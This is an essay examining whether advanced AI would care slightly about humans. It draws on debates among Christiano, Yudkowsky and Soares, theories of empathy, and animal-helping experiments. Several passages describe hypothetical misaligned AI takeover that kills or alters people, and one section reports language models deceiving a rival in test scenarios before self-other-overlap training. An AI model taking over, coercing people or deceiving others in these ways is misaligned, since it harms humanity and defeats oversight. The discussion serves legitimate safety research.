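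Yudkowsky expects factors like these to produce something other than kindness. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat because these foods kept our ancestors alive, and that taste led humans to invent ice cream. Similarly, an AI rewarded in training for pleasing people might end up wanting some strange substitute. Christiano replies that in Yudkowsky's own account, human niceness survived in conditions very unlike the ones that produced it, so Yudkowsky needs to explain why the same couldn't happen in an AI.

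We can't use humans to decide whether the factors multiply or add. Humans have all ten factors because the list was based on them, and a species with all ten would be kind under either rule. A more useful test would be a creature that has only some of the factors.

### Soares on ways to satisfy a preference

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences "in precisely the right way", the people alive now would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that an AI would find the right way, and he also doubts that humans themselves are pseudokind in Christiano's sense.

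If an AI set aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people whatever they wished for, Soares expects that only the most careful people would end up alive and well. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some would commit themselves to one permanently if they had the power. It is even harder to say what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean, or whether the AI should let the baby grow into an adult who will want different things.

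Soares would want an AI to satisfy what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An AI could instead satisfy the preferences people state, or the ones their behaviour reveals. Soares says a superintelligence could work out which of these we would choose, but would have no particular reason to prefer it.

His doubt about humans comes from how he thinks they would treat the weak if they could change them. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. Likewise, he expects that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it about friendship instead of simply giving it what it wanted. The price of kindness doesn't matter here, because satisfying the fish and changing them would cost the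 same.

Christiano replies that ordinary people don't help like this. If they are trying to help creatures who strongly dislike the result, they try something else. He grants that some utilitarians might, without reflection, "help" humans in a way most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thinks this is unusual, because most people would ask the creatures what they want and respect their wish not to be murdered. He imagines a weaker species discussing the arrival of humans. One member hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by killing them, will leave them a tiny share of the universe, while another is sure that the humans will impose changes as bad as death. Christiano considers the hopeful one more realistic, since trying to respect someone's preferences often involves respecting their independence.

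Soares answered that creatures without very consistent preferences could agree to each step of a series and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the beginning. This is a weakness in relying on consent, and it affects people too when they agree to one small compromise after another. But another participant pointed out that someone who worries about doing this to a weaker species can interfere less. Leaving creatures alone avoids most of the philosophical problems Soares raises, though an AI would still have to leave us the sunlight.

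Soares still thought an AI would probably kill everyone, but the exchange led him to give more weight to the possibility that it would keep the existing humans and alter them in some direction it preferred. He thought this outcome might deserve at least a 1 in 1,000 chance if preferences about existing agents are a common result of arbitrary drives. He partly conceded that an AI might care about people at all, but hardly conceded that they would like the result.

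### The 2025 answer

Soares and Yudkowsky developed this position in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference from every idea in its training, and suspect that doing so is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. But they assume for the sake of argument that it does, and that "free people getting what they want" becomes one of its millions or billions of preferences.

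They still expect things to go badly, because preferences interfere with one another. Humans want to preserve nature, but many would also like to get rid of parasites that eat their hosts alive. With enough power, we would probably preserve an edited version of nature. An AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to change them as well.

The phrase "free people getting what they want" can also be read in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. They also imagine one that holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and one that decides all animals count nearly equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. These examples are illustrations, not predictions, and they are easy to think of only once we stop assuming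 that the AI shares our unspoken values.

Christiano's measure makes kindness look like a separate allocation, with a trillionth of the available resources set aside for weak agents to use as they like. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI with some humanlike values differs from an AI that has all of them but gives them little weight, and that only the second would treat us well once its other wants were satisfied.

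The warning applies most strongly to an AI with several preferences about people. A drive to make paperclips puts an AI in competition with humans for matter and energy, but it gives the AI no reason to change how the few humans it keeps live. An AI that also wanted people to be predictable, or to praise it, would have such a reason. Training on human conversation could plausibly produce these preferences along with any kindness.

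Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target. They accept that developers might one day hit it without listing every human value, by building an AI that wants to do what people mean. Such an AI would resemble Christiano's helper, who finds out what the beneficiary wants and acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think building one is far beyond current methods, whereas Christiano thinks a weak version could arise without anyone knowing how to produce it. The examples in the supplement show that an AI could miss the target in many ways, but they don't show how often it would.

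Several of the examples also leave people alive, so they count against a good future more than against survival. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might survive but consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely. They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save his life but leave him paralysed.

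### Christiano's estimate of the danger

Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and thinks a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. He objects to claims that death is nearly certain, partly because he thinks they make people who warn about AI look unreasonable.

He thinks indifference is a less likely cause of those deaths than several others. If powerful AIs fight one another, one that gets ahead by a few days might win a much larger share of everything, so each has a strong reason to seize what humans need. An AI that is only moderately powerful might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it has no other way to control them. An AI might also have a goal that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre.

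A small amount of kindness is little help in the first two cases, because sparing people now requires a large sacrifice. An AI that would give up a millionth of its resources for us won't give up a tenth of its chance of winning a war to spare us.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave similarly rough odds in the discussion of Soares's post. He first estimated a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people. He later lowered this to about 20 percent, and put the chance that it would kill more than half at about 40 percent. In Redwood's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he still expected a takeover to kill a large fraction of humanity, but thought literal extinction unlikely. He added that moderate disagreements about the death toll probably shouldn't change what anyone does about the risk.

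## Does understanding another's pain make a mind care about it?

If slight kindness depends on the quirks of particular minds, as Christiano thinks, an important one could be how humans understand each other's feelings. People seem to work out what others feel partly by using the brain processes that produce their own feelings, so they may come to share some of the feeling. An AI able to outmanoeuvre humans would need to understand them well. If understanding tends to bring feeling with it, such an AI might care about people without anyone planning it.

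### Using oneself as a model

In 1986 the philosopher Robert Gordon proposed that people predict one another by putting themselves in the other's place. Someone who wonders whether a friend will enjoy a horror film can imagine watching it herself, then allow for the friend being braver, without needing a theory of fear.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace our wincing at other people's injuries to our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place. They say this shortcut worked because both brains were of the same kind. An AI doesn't start with anything like a human brain, so it can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, and has to learn a model of humans from scratch. Soares adds in *Niceness is unnatural* that an AI might have no single counterpart to pain. If many separate parts of it did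 what pain does in us, there would be no particular response for the thought of a suffering human to trigger.

Artificial agents can, however, use themselves as models for understanding one another. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues designed a method in which an agent uses its own estimates of what is worth doing to infer what another agent wants. For example, an agent that likes green balls can use that preference to help it understand one that likes red balls. If resemblance matters as much as Yudkowsky and Soares think, an AI might feel for other AIs more easily than for people.

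### How a selfish learner might come to care

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, argues in his essay *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy didn't have to evolve as a separate ability. In his account, a brain builds a detailed model of the world from what it senses, but its built-in rewards and punishments are crude signals such as sweetness or pain. It can't try every situation to find out which ones are rewarding, so it learns a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a new situation would be from past ones. Planning depends on these estimates because the brain has to judge situations it has only imagined.

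The world model groups similar things together. "A hand touching a hot stove" is a useful concept no matter whose hand it is, and Millidge thinks that keeping entirely separate concepts for oneself and for others would take at least twice the storage and data. So the brain represents another person's burn much as it represents a burn to its own body. The reward model has learned to rate burns as bad, so it rates the other person's burn as somewhat bad too. Since the brain uses these ratings to choose plans, it will tend to avoid plans in which somebody else gets burnt, even though its built-in rewards concern only itself.

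On Millidge's account, a mind could understand others without caring about them. He expects any sufficiently powerful predictor to develop theory of mind, because other people's thoughts help to predict what they will do. But a planner that could look up the exact value of every situation would have excellent theory of mind and no empathy. He thinks concern arises because real minds have to estimate these values, and their estimates for one situation carry over to similar ones.

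He predicts that empathy will come in degrees and that people will feel more for creatures that resemble them. Both seem to be true, but an evolutionary account based on kinship and alliances predicts them too. He is less sure how greater intelligence would affect empathy. A more intelligent mind might extend its empathy further, or it might draw finer distinctions between itself and others.

### Tofu and feta

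Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's social instincts, thinks a mind learns almost immediately to separate its own experiences from other people's. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he compares this to learning to tell tofu from feta. A child who loves tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but forms a separate opinion after tasting it. Byrnes says the same should happen with "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu". Someone watching Ahmed eat tastes nothing and stays hungry, so if their reward model predicted any pleasure, that prediction is corrected.

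Suppose a learner predicts its own pain by adding two signals, one that is active whenever anyone's toe is crushed and one that is active only when the toe is its own. Its own injuries cause 10 units of pain and activate both signals, so a simple learner might give each a weight of 5. The first time it sees someone else's toe crushed, it predicts 5 units of pain for itself but feels none. If each sighting reduces the remaining error by a tenth, the prediction falls to about 0.6 units after 20 sightings in a row.

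This learner needs only one concept of a crushed toe, plus a record of whose toe it is. It needs that record anyway to respond to its own injuries. So we don't think saving storage preserves the overlap between feeling its own pain and feeling someone else's.

Byrnes had raised a similar objection about chocolate in the comments on Millidge's essay. Millidge answered that people do lose some empathy with experience, and that the brain may have machinery that turns a feeling picked up from someone else into a reward or a punishment, depending on whether that person is a friend or an enemy. He also agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. Byrnes, for his part, accepts that a mind still uses the same concept of a hurt toe for itself and for others after it has learned to feel differently about the two, and he thinks evolution may have built our social instincts partly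 on that overlap. Their views are therefore fairly close, but they still disagree about how much empathy would remain without such evolved machinery.

Some of the reaction to another's pain might last because reacting needlessly does little harm. Byrnes points out that tensing one's stomach at every flash in the corner of the eye is worthwhile even if a blow follows only 2 percent of the time. Learning may likewise never remove a needless wince. Giving up food to help a stranger does the helper much more harm, so a learner has more reason to correct that.

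The overlap could also last if it leads to correct predictions. One of Byrnes's commenters imagined a very social species whose young can't look after themselves. Other individuals' well-being would predict the young's own, so learning wouldn't correct the overlap. Byrnes replied that people readily drop childhood habits when circumstances change. For example, he never drove a car as a child, but started without hesitation when he was old enough. A species like this might learn to value its carers' welfare, but it would have less reason to keep valuing the welfare of someone who could never affect its own.

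### Is caring one small addition?

Kaj Sotala, in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), also thinks that caring requires something extra, but he expects it to be small. Two people carrying a table usually know without speaking which end each should take, because each roughly simulates what the other wants. Sotala thinks we run such simulations in nearly every social situation, and that kindness needs only one more component, which makes us value the simulated person getting what she wants. For example, he has no particular interest in ball-jointed dolls, but he is happy when a friend who collects them gets a new one.

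Sotala accepts that our history shaped the complicated rules for when people care about others and when they envy or fear them instead. But he thinks an AI that follows instructions well already has most of what it needs to care about people, because it must simulate them to some extent. A commenter on *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* objected that the same reasoning applies to any goal an AI understands. For example, an advanced AI will know what people mean by "not killing everyone", so it would only have to value that.

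We think the objection is right. A short description of a component doesn't show that training tends to produce it, and an accurate simulation of a person's wishes is as useful for thwarting them as for fulfilling them. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), artificial agents take another's perspective by using matching models of self and other, but their concern for the other comes from an additional parameter, λ. A designer could presumably set λ to zero and leave the understanding intact.

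Sotala acknowledges a further risk in his proposal, that an AI might attach itself to the wishes of one person or a small group and care about nobody else.

### What brain scans show

In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 women while an electrode painfully stimulated either the woman being scanned or her male partner, who sat nearby. She knew from a signal when he was in pain. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* reports that some regions responded only to the woman's own pain, but parts of the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex also responded to her partner's.

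Activity in these regions doesn't prove that someone is feeling pain, because the regions also respond to many other striking events. In 2016, Tim Salomons and colleagues pricked two people born unable to feel pain and four healthy volunteers, and saw much the same network respond in both groups. That year, Anjali Krishnan and colleagues found one pattern of activity across the whole brain that predicted how intense people's own pain was, and another that predicted their response to pictures of injuries. Neither pattern predicted the other experience better than chance.

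Other experiments suggest that some of the overlap is real. A scanner averages over many thousands of neurons at each point, so Maria Carrillo and colleagues (2019) recorded individual neurons in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex. Some responded both when the rat was in pain and when it saw another rat receive a shock. Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) gave people a fake painkiller, which reduced both the pain they felt and the pain they attributed to someone else.

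People who have never felt pain can still respond to it in others. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2009) found that people with a lifelong insensitivity to pain showed normal responses in the insula and cingulate when they saw others being hurt. This is only slight encouragement that an AI could respond to pain without having felt it, because these people had human brains and had felt fear and grief.

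This evidence doesn't decide between Millidge and Byrnes, because both expect a brain to represent its own pain and other people's pain in overlapping ways. They disagree about whether the overlap can sustain concern by itself, and a scan of an adult who already has human social instincts can't show what would happen without those instincts.

### Understanding without feeling

Many psychopaths understand other people well enough to manipulate them. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 other people. The participants watched films of hands touching each other affectionately, painfully or in rejection, and later received similar touches. While simply watching, the psychopathic group showed less activity in the brain regions involved in experiencing such touches. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most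 of the difference disappeared.

So these offenders seemed able to simulate the feelings but didn't usually do so unprompted. Even though their brain activity was nearly normal when they were asked to, that doesn't show that they cared about the people in the films.

Millidge argues that psychopathy involves more than a lack of empathy. Because it often comes with blunted emotions and difficulty learning from punishment, he suggests that psychopaths have poor reward models in general. That would explain why others' pain affects them less, but it doesn't explain as easily why an instruction made so much difference in Meffert's study. That result fits better with the idea that something else normally switches the simulation on, whether an evolved drive or a learned habit of attention.

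### Why do rats free their companions?

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena where its cagemate was shut in a narrow tube, with a door that only the free rat could open. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door. Only 5 of 40 did so when the tube was empty or held a toy. Rats kept opening the door even when it released the companion into a separate space. When a second tube contained chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes and usually left some chocolate for the other rat.

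The rats may have freed their companions just to have company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) found that whether rats opened the door depended heavily on whether doing so led to social contact. Bartal's later work suggests distress as another motive, since rats given an anti-anxiety drug were less likely to free a companion but still opened a tube for chocolate. A rat that opens the door to end its own distress is helping its companion, but not for the companion's sake.

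Bartal and colleagues also reported in 2014 that rats freed strangers of a familiar strain but not of an unfamiliar one. White rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not other white rats. If empathy depended only on physical resemblance, they would have done the reverse. Millidge could reply that a rat's learned model of the world groups it with the rats it grew up with.

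Millidge also mentions evidence that rats won't pull a lever for food if it gives another rat a painful shock. In a 1959 experiment of this kind by Russell Church, the reluctance faded as the rats got used to their neighbour's reactions, but it lasted longer in rats that had previously been shocked at the same time as another rat. This fits Byrnes's argument, which predicts that the reluctance will fade when another's pain has no consequences for the observer and last longer when the observer has been hurt at the same time. However, animals get used to startling sights and sounds for many reasons, so the experiment is only modest support.

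Human infants may get similar pairings of their own feelings with other people's expressions. Heyes (2018) separates an automatic bodily response to another's emotion from more deliberate empathy, and argues that we learn much of the automatic response through social contact. When adults imitate a happy baby's smile, for example, the baby sees a smile while feeling happy. If the response develops this way, a mind without such contact might never acquire it.

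### Training overlap into language models

Developers could try to create the overlap deliberately. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that extreme altruists show more overlap than usual between their responses to their own distress and to other people's, and that people with psychopathic traits show less. They gave language models pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model itself and one about a burglar called Bob, and used gradient descent to reduce the difference between the model's internal activity on the two.

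In the test scenario, the model's role is to steal a valuable object. Bob wants to steal it too, and asks which room it is in. Pointing him to a room with a cheap object instead counts as deception. The researchers also tested the model on a treasure-hunt story that they hadn't used in training.

| Model | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training | Deceptive in the treasure hunt after training |
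|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. After training, they could still say where Bob believed an object was at least 95 percent of the time, so they hadn't simply confused him with themselves. The starting rates of deception may depend a good deal on the set-up, since a workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reported rates for Mistral of 95.2 percent before training and 15.9 percent after.

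These results concern honesty, and nobody tested whether the models would give up anything for Bob. A model has no reason to mislead itself about where the valuable object is, and the training may just have carried the honest answer over to Bob. Replying to critics, Vaiana wrote that if the honest, self-related activity dominated, that was in some sense exactly what the researchers wanted. He added that the only question was whether the training could remove deception under the paper's own conditions.

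Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simple agent that earned rewards for luring another into a trap. Overlap training made it behave much more like an honest agent, even though deception still earned rewards. This shows that overlap can survive an incentive to remove it as long as something actively maintains it. To test Byrnes's argument, they would have had to stop the overlap training and keep rewarding deception.

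Later work leaves that question open. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) reports conditions under which small networks playing a cooperative game develop patterns like those of mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Millidge predicted such patterns in artificial agents, but Byrnes also expects shared concepts, so the finding is consistent with both views. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises overlap training for relying mainly on intuition, and points out that it depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others.

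### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could try to resolve the disagreement by training an agent whose reward depends only on what happens to it. The agent would learn its own world model and reward model while living among similar agents. It would see them get hurt thousands of times, with no effect on its own reward. Its training would include no human writing, since it could copy kindness from that, and no extra term that preserved the overlap. At intervals, the researchers would let it give up a little reward to spare another agent some pain, with no chance of getting anything in return.

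If Byrnes is right, the agent may help early on, but it will stop as it learns that only its own injuries hurt it. If it keeps helping at a steady rate as its experience and model size grow, then Millidge is right that a purely selfish reward can produce lasting concern for others.

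## Which animals help others, and what made human ancestors helpful

High intelligence has evolved independently several times, which gives us a rough way to test where helpfulness comes from. If intelligence makes animals kind, the most intelligent species should be the most helpful, however they live. If helpfulness instead comes from a way of life, such as raising young together, a small-brained monkey could be more helpful than a chimpanzee.

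### Helping relatives

Biologists usually write Hamilton's rule for helping relatives as

rb > c.

Measured in offspring, c is the number the helper gives up, b is the extra number the recipient raises, and r is their relatedness. Suppose a young bird gives up one chick of her own (c = 1) to work at another nest, where her help lets three more chicks survive (b = 3). If the nest belongs to her full sister (r = 0.5), rb is 1.5, which is more than c, so a gene for helping spreads. If it belongs to a first cousin (r = 0.125), rb is only 0.375, so the gene dies out.

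Counting copies of the gene gives the same answer. Her own chick would have had a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it from her. Each of her sister's chicks has a 1 in 4 chance of carrying the same copy, so three of them carry 0.75 copies on average. Each of her cousin's chicks has a 1 in 16 chance, so together they carry less than 0.19 copies on average.

The rule doesn't include intelligence. The bird needn't know any of these numbers, because selection keeps habits that work well enough on average, such as feeding any chick that begs in its nest. Because reed warblers have this habit, they feed young cuckoos that have pushed the warblers' own eggs out. A habit that evolved to help relatives can therefore benefit unrelated animals.

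### Clever animals with separate histories

Elephants and dolphins help companions in trouble. In Kenya in 2003, Iain Douglas-Hamilton's team watched a dying matriarch, Eleanor, collapse. Grace, the matriarch of a different family, used her tusks to lift Eleanor back onto her feet and tried to make her walk. After an explosion stunned a dolphin off Florida in the 1950s, observers saw two others hold it up so that it could breathe. But male dolphins also form groups to control females, and some adult dolphins kill calves. Elephants and dolphins both have large brains, but they also raise one calf at a time over many years and depend on companions, so we can't tell from them which of these traits matters for helping.

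Octopuses are a more informative example, because they are clever but show little social care. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, and they have since evolved about half a billion neurons and can open jars. Most species live alone, and many eat smaller octopuses. A female usually guards her eggs without eating and dies around the time they hatch, so she never raises her young. At a site off eastern Australia where octopuses gather, researchers have filmed them throwing silt and shells at one another. However, octopuses are far less intelligent than humans, and few people have looked for helping among them.

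Researchers have tested birds more often. In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern taught African grey parrots and blue-headed macaws to trade tokens for food. They then gave tokens to a bird that couldn't reach the experimenter but could pass them to a neighbour that could still trade. Seven of the eight greys passed tokens without being trained to, but the macaws hardly helped at all. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes control tests in which the next compartment was empty or the neighbour couldn't trade either. The greys passed fewer tokens in the controls. Von Bayern suggests in the Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food* that parrots tolerate a partner being better off because they pair for life and do well or badly together.

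Other clever animals have failed similar tests. In *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics*, ravens traded nearly all their tokens for themselves when they could, but gave none to group members when giving meant losing food. When researchers gave tokens to gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, only the orangutans consistently handed them over on request, according to *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*. Orangutans are the least sociable of the four. They didn't at first consider whether a token was useful to their partner, though two learned to.

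Experiments like these make species hard to compare, because a bird that fails may be unkind or may not have understood the tokens. A fair comparison needs one simple test that many species can pass.

### One test for fifteen primate species

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave such a test to 24 groups from 15 species, including lemurs, monkeys, apes and kindergarten children in Zurich. They put food on a sliding board outside the cage. An animal could bring the board within reach by pulling a handle, but the handle was more than two arms' lengths from the food, and the board slid away when the animal let go. The animal therefore could not get the food for itself, but it could walk away from the food, pull the handle and hold it while a companion ate.

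Each animal first learned to pull in food for itself. The groups then had five test sessions of 70 trials, alternating with control sessions in which the board was empty. The researchers scored each species by how often its members fed one another in the last two sessions, after they'd had plenty of time to learn that pulling got them nothing. They counted only animals that pulled significantly more often when there was food for others. Groups that kept helping had another round in which a grid stopped anyone from reaching the food. An animal that pulled only because the sight of food excited it should have kept pulling, while one that wanted to feed its companions should have lost interest.

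The researchers compared several possible causes of helping. The best predictor was how much care infants received from animals other than their mothers. The next best was whether the species formed pair bonds, but it fitted the data 16 points worse on a standard statistical score, where a gap of 10 usually means the worse model has almost no support. Social tolerance, measured by how evenly a group shared food that was easy to monopolise, was 18 points worse. Brain size was 20 points worse and only weakly related to helping, with larger-brained species helping slightly less. Cooperative hunting and close bonds between males did worse still. The children helped about as much as the trend among the other primates predicted for a species with so much shared care.

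The result counts against the idea that intelligence makes primates helpful. It also bears on whether the causes of kindness multiply or add up, because marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, have only some of the human causes. Marmoset fathers and older siblings carry and feed the infants, but the species has no language and nothing like tribal politics. Marmosets still fed one another in most trials, so at least this kind of helping doesn't require everything on Yudkowsky's list.

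But the evidence for shared care comes from few independent cases. Apart from humans, the only species in the sample with helpers in the full sense were marmosets and two kinds of tamarin, all from one family, the callitrichids. Some other trait inherited from their common ancestor may have made them helpful. The researchers also tested 11 of the 15 species in only one group each, as *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) points out, so an unusual group could have misrepresented its species.

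Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, doubt that the captive animals' behaviour is a good guide to behaviour in the wild. Wild callitrichids give food almost entirely to the young, mostly by letting them take it after they beg, and reported transfers between adults are largely thefts by the dominant female. Meerkats also raise pups together, yet they failed a different helping test. Dominant female meerkats often kill their subordinates' pups, and in one survey of mammals, other meerkats caused about a fifth of meerkat deaths, the highest share for any species surveyed.

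The test measures willingness to help a group member without being asked, so even a perfect score wouldn't establish kindness as we have defined it. Pulling a handle took little effort. The food went to companions who could return the favour, and the marmosets had no chance to feed a stranger too weak to do so.

### Crows and parrots take the same test

Researchers later adapted the apparatus for birds, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. A bird that landed on one perch tipped a seesaw and brought food within reach of another perch. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues tested eight species of the crow family (*Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, 2020), and Brucks, Dam and colleagues tested four species of parrot (*Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, 2025).

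| Species | Do helpers feed the young or the nesting female? | Trials in which birds delivered food |
|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98% and 64% (two groups) |
| Carrion crow | Yes | 57% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | 70% and 0% (two groups) |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | 33% |
| Common raven | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | 16% |
| Rook | No | 2% |
| Siberian jay | No | 0% and 0% (two groups) |
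| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% |
| Galah | No | 78% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% |

The crow family figures include only birds that landed more often when they could feed another bird than in the control trials, whereas the parrot figures include every bird.

Species with helpers did well, but so did some without them. Ravens and rooks are among the cleverest birds, but they gave little to others. New Caledonian crows, known for making tools, gave a lot in a group of three and nothing in a group of two. Horn and colleagues found that shared care of young predicted helping among females, while males were more helpful in species that nest in colonies. Among parrots, however, males of territorial species helped more than males of the one colony-nesting species.

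The African greys had passed tokens generously in 2020 but came last in this test, while the macaws, which had hardly helped before, delivered food in nearly every trial. Brucks and colleagues suggest that a few greys kept the others away from the feeding perch, which couldn't happen when they were tested in pairs. When the researchers repeated the test some weeks later, the greys' score rose from 25 to 82.5 percent.

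Some of the helping may also have had a selfish motive. In every sixth trial, a bird could feed itself, and two galahs and two eclectus parrots learned to step on the perch repeatedly to make that trial come sooner. Excluding these four birds lowered the eclectus parrots' success rate over all sessions from 99 to 49 percent.

We think shared care is still the best predictor of helping tested across species, but it looks much weaker when the bird results are added to the primate results. Intelligence is a worse predictor, because clever species are among both the most and the least helpful, and the same birds can move from one extreme to the other when the test changes.

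### Bonobos and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees and bonobos have similar brains and are equally close relatives of ours, so a large difference between them probably comes from how they live. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, 58 of them observed and the rest inferred or suspected. Most attackers were male, most victims belonged to other communities, and attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. Chimpanzees did not kill more often where people had disturbed them more.

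Researchers recorded one suspected killing among the bonobos. They had watched the bonobos for a total of 92 years, compared with 426 for the chimpanzees. At the chimpanzees' rate, we would expect about 33 killings in 92 years.

Animals that refrain from killing each other may still not help each other, though. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) gave 13 bonobos two food-giving tests, one based on Burkart's, and found no sign that they wanted to feed one another. In other experiments, bonobos have opened doors to let companions eat with them, but they may have done so because they wanted company.

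Chimpanzees can be generous. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, found that chimpanzees gave group members a valuable resource even though doing so left them somewhat worse off, and that the more tolerant groups gave more. Van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023), in *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, found that an ape's group was a better predictor than its species of how peacefully it fed beside others. So chimpanzees and bonobos differ clearly in lethal violence but much less clearly in everyday generosity. Neither difference seems to have much to do with intelligence.

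### Why human mothers needed help

A chimpanzee mother carries her infant almost constantly and does nearly all the work of raising it, while human mothers everywhere get help. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of childcare after early infancy. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that this arrangement began early and shaped how our ancestors' minds evolved. In her account, infants with several possible carers had to work out who was willing to help and win them over, so those who were good at reading and engaging other people were more likely to survive. Adults also had to want to feed children who weren't theirs.

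The first part of Hrdy's argument explains why humans became good at understanding others and keen to please them, but neither trait amounts to kindness. The second part comes closer to explaining kindness, because adults who feel an urge to help a hungry child may feel it for many children, including some they aren't related to.

Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, argue that shared care also came before large brains. Primates with larger brains grow up more slowly and have fewer young. They estimate that an ape raising its young without help could not have a brain larger than about 665 cubic centimetres, because it would reproduce too slowly to avoid extinction. The average woman's brain is about 1,213 cubic centimetres. With help, mothers could wean a child early and have another before the first could look after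 itself. Fossil teeth suggest that early weaning came before the largest brains.

If this is right, helpfulness allowed our ancestors to become intelligent, rather than the other way around. It would also be a reason to expect kindness in some aliens, since any species whose clever young take many years to grow might need shared care first. But we can't tell from one species whether this is the only route to intelligence. Octopuses become clever without being raised by anyone, though not nearly as clever as humans.

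Thornton and colleagues dispute a related claim, that shared care tends to produce large brains. Callitrichids separated from their nearest relatives 20 million years ago and still have small brains for their size. A mother with helpers could use the energy she saves to have more babies rather than babies with larger brains, and callitrichids seem to have done this. Shared care could still be necessary for human-sized brains, even if it isn't enough to produce them.

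Shared care of the young, one plausible cause of human helpfulness, is uncommon, but it has evolved in many animals besides hominids. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* estimates that animals other than the parents help to raise the young in 9 percent of bird species and perhaps 3 percent of mammals.

### Did humans tame themselves?

Richard Wrangham and Brian Hare think humans and bonobos became gentler through a process like the taming of dogs. They compare it to an experiment that Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959, in which he bred only the foxes that were least fearful and aggressive towards people. Within a few decades their descendants wagged their tails at visitors, and many had floppy ears or patchy coats. Hare found that their cubs were also as good as puppies at following a human's pointing finger, although nobody had bred them for it. He and Wrangham think selection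 against aggression produced social skill and tolerance as side effects.

Nobody bred our ancestors, so the theory needs to explain what removed aggressive individuals. Wrangham suggests that once people could talk, the weaker men in a group could plan together to kill a bully at little risk to themselves. Over many generations, men with violent tempers left fewer children. Among bonobos, female alliances that stood up to males might have had the same effect.

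Some of the evidence has weakened. Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had favoured tame and unusually coloured animals decades earlier, so at least some of these traits predated his experiment. In 2024 Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported that male bonobos at one site were aggressive towards one another nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees at another, even though bonobos almost never kill. Tolerance has also not reliably predicted helping. In Horn and colleagues' corvids, groups that shared access to food more evenly gave no more to one another.

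Wrangham's mechanism also seems to explain calm better than kindness. Executions would remove men who lost their tempers, and planning them required calm. A patient man who cared about nobody could avoid execution and even organize the executions of others. The theory explains why humans can sit peacefully beside strangers, but another cause is needed to explain why they care about them.

### Allies against other groups

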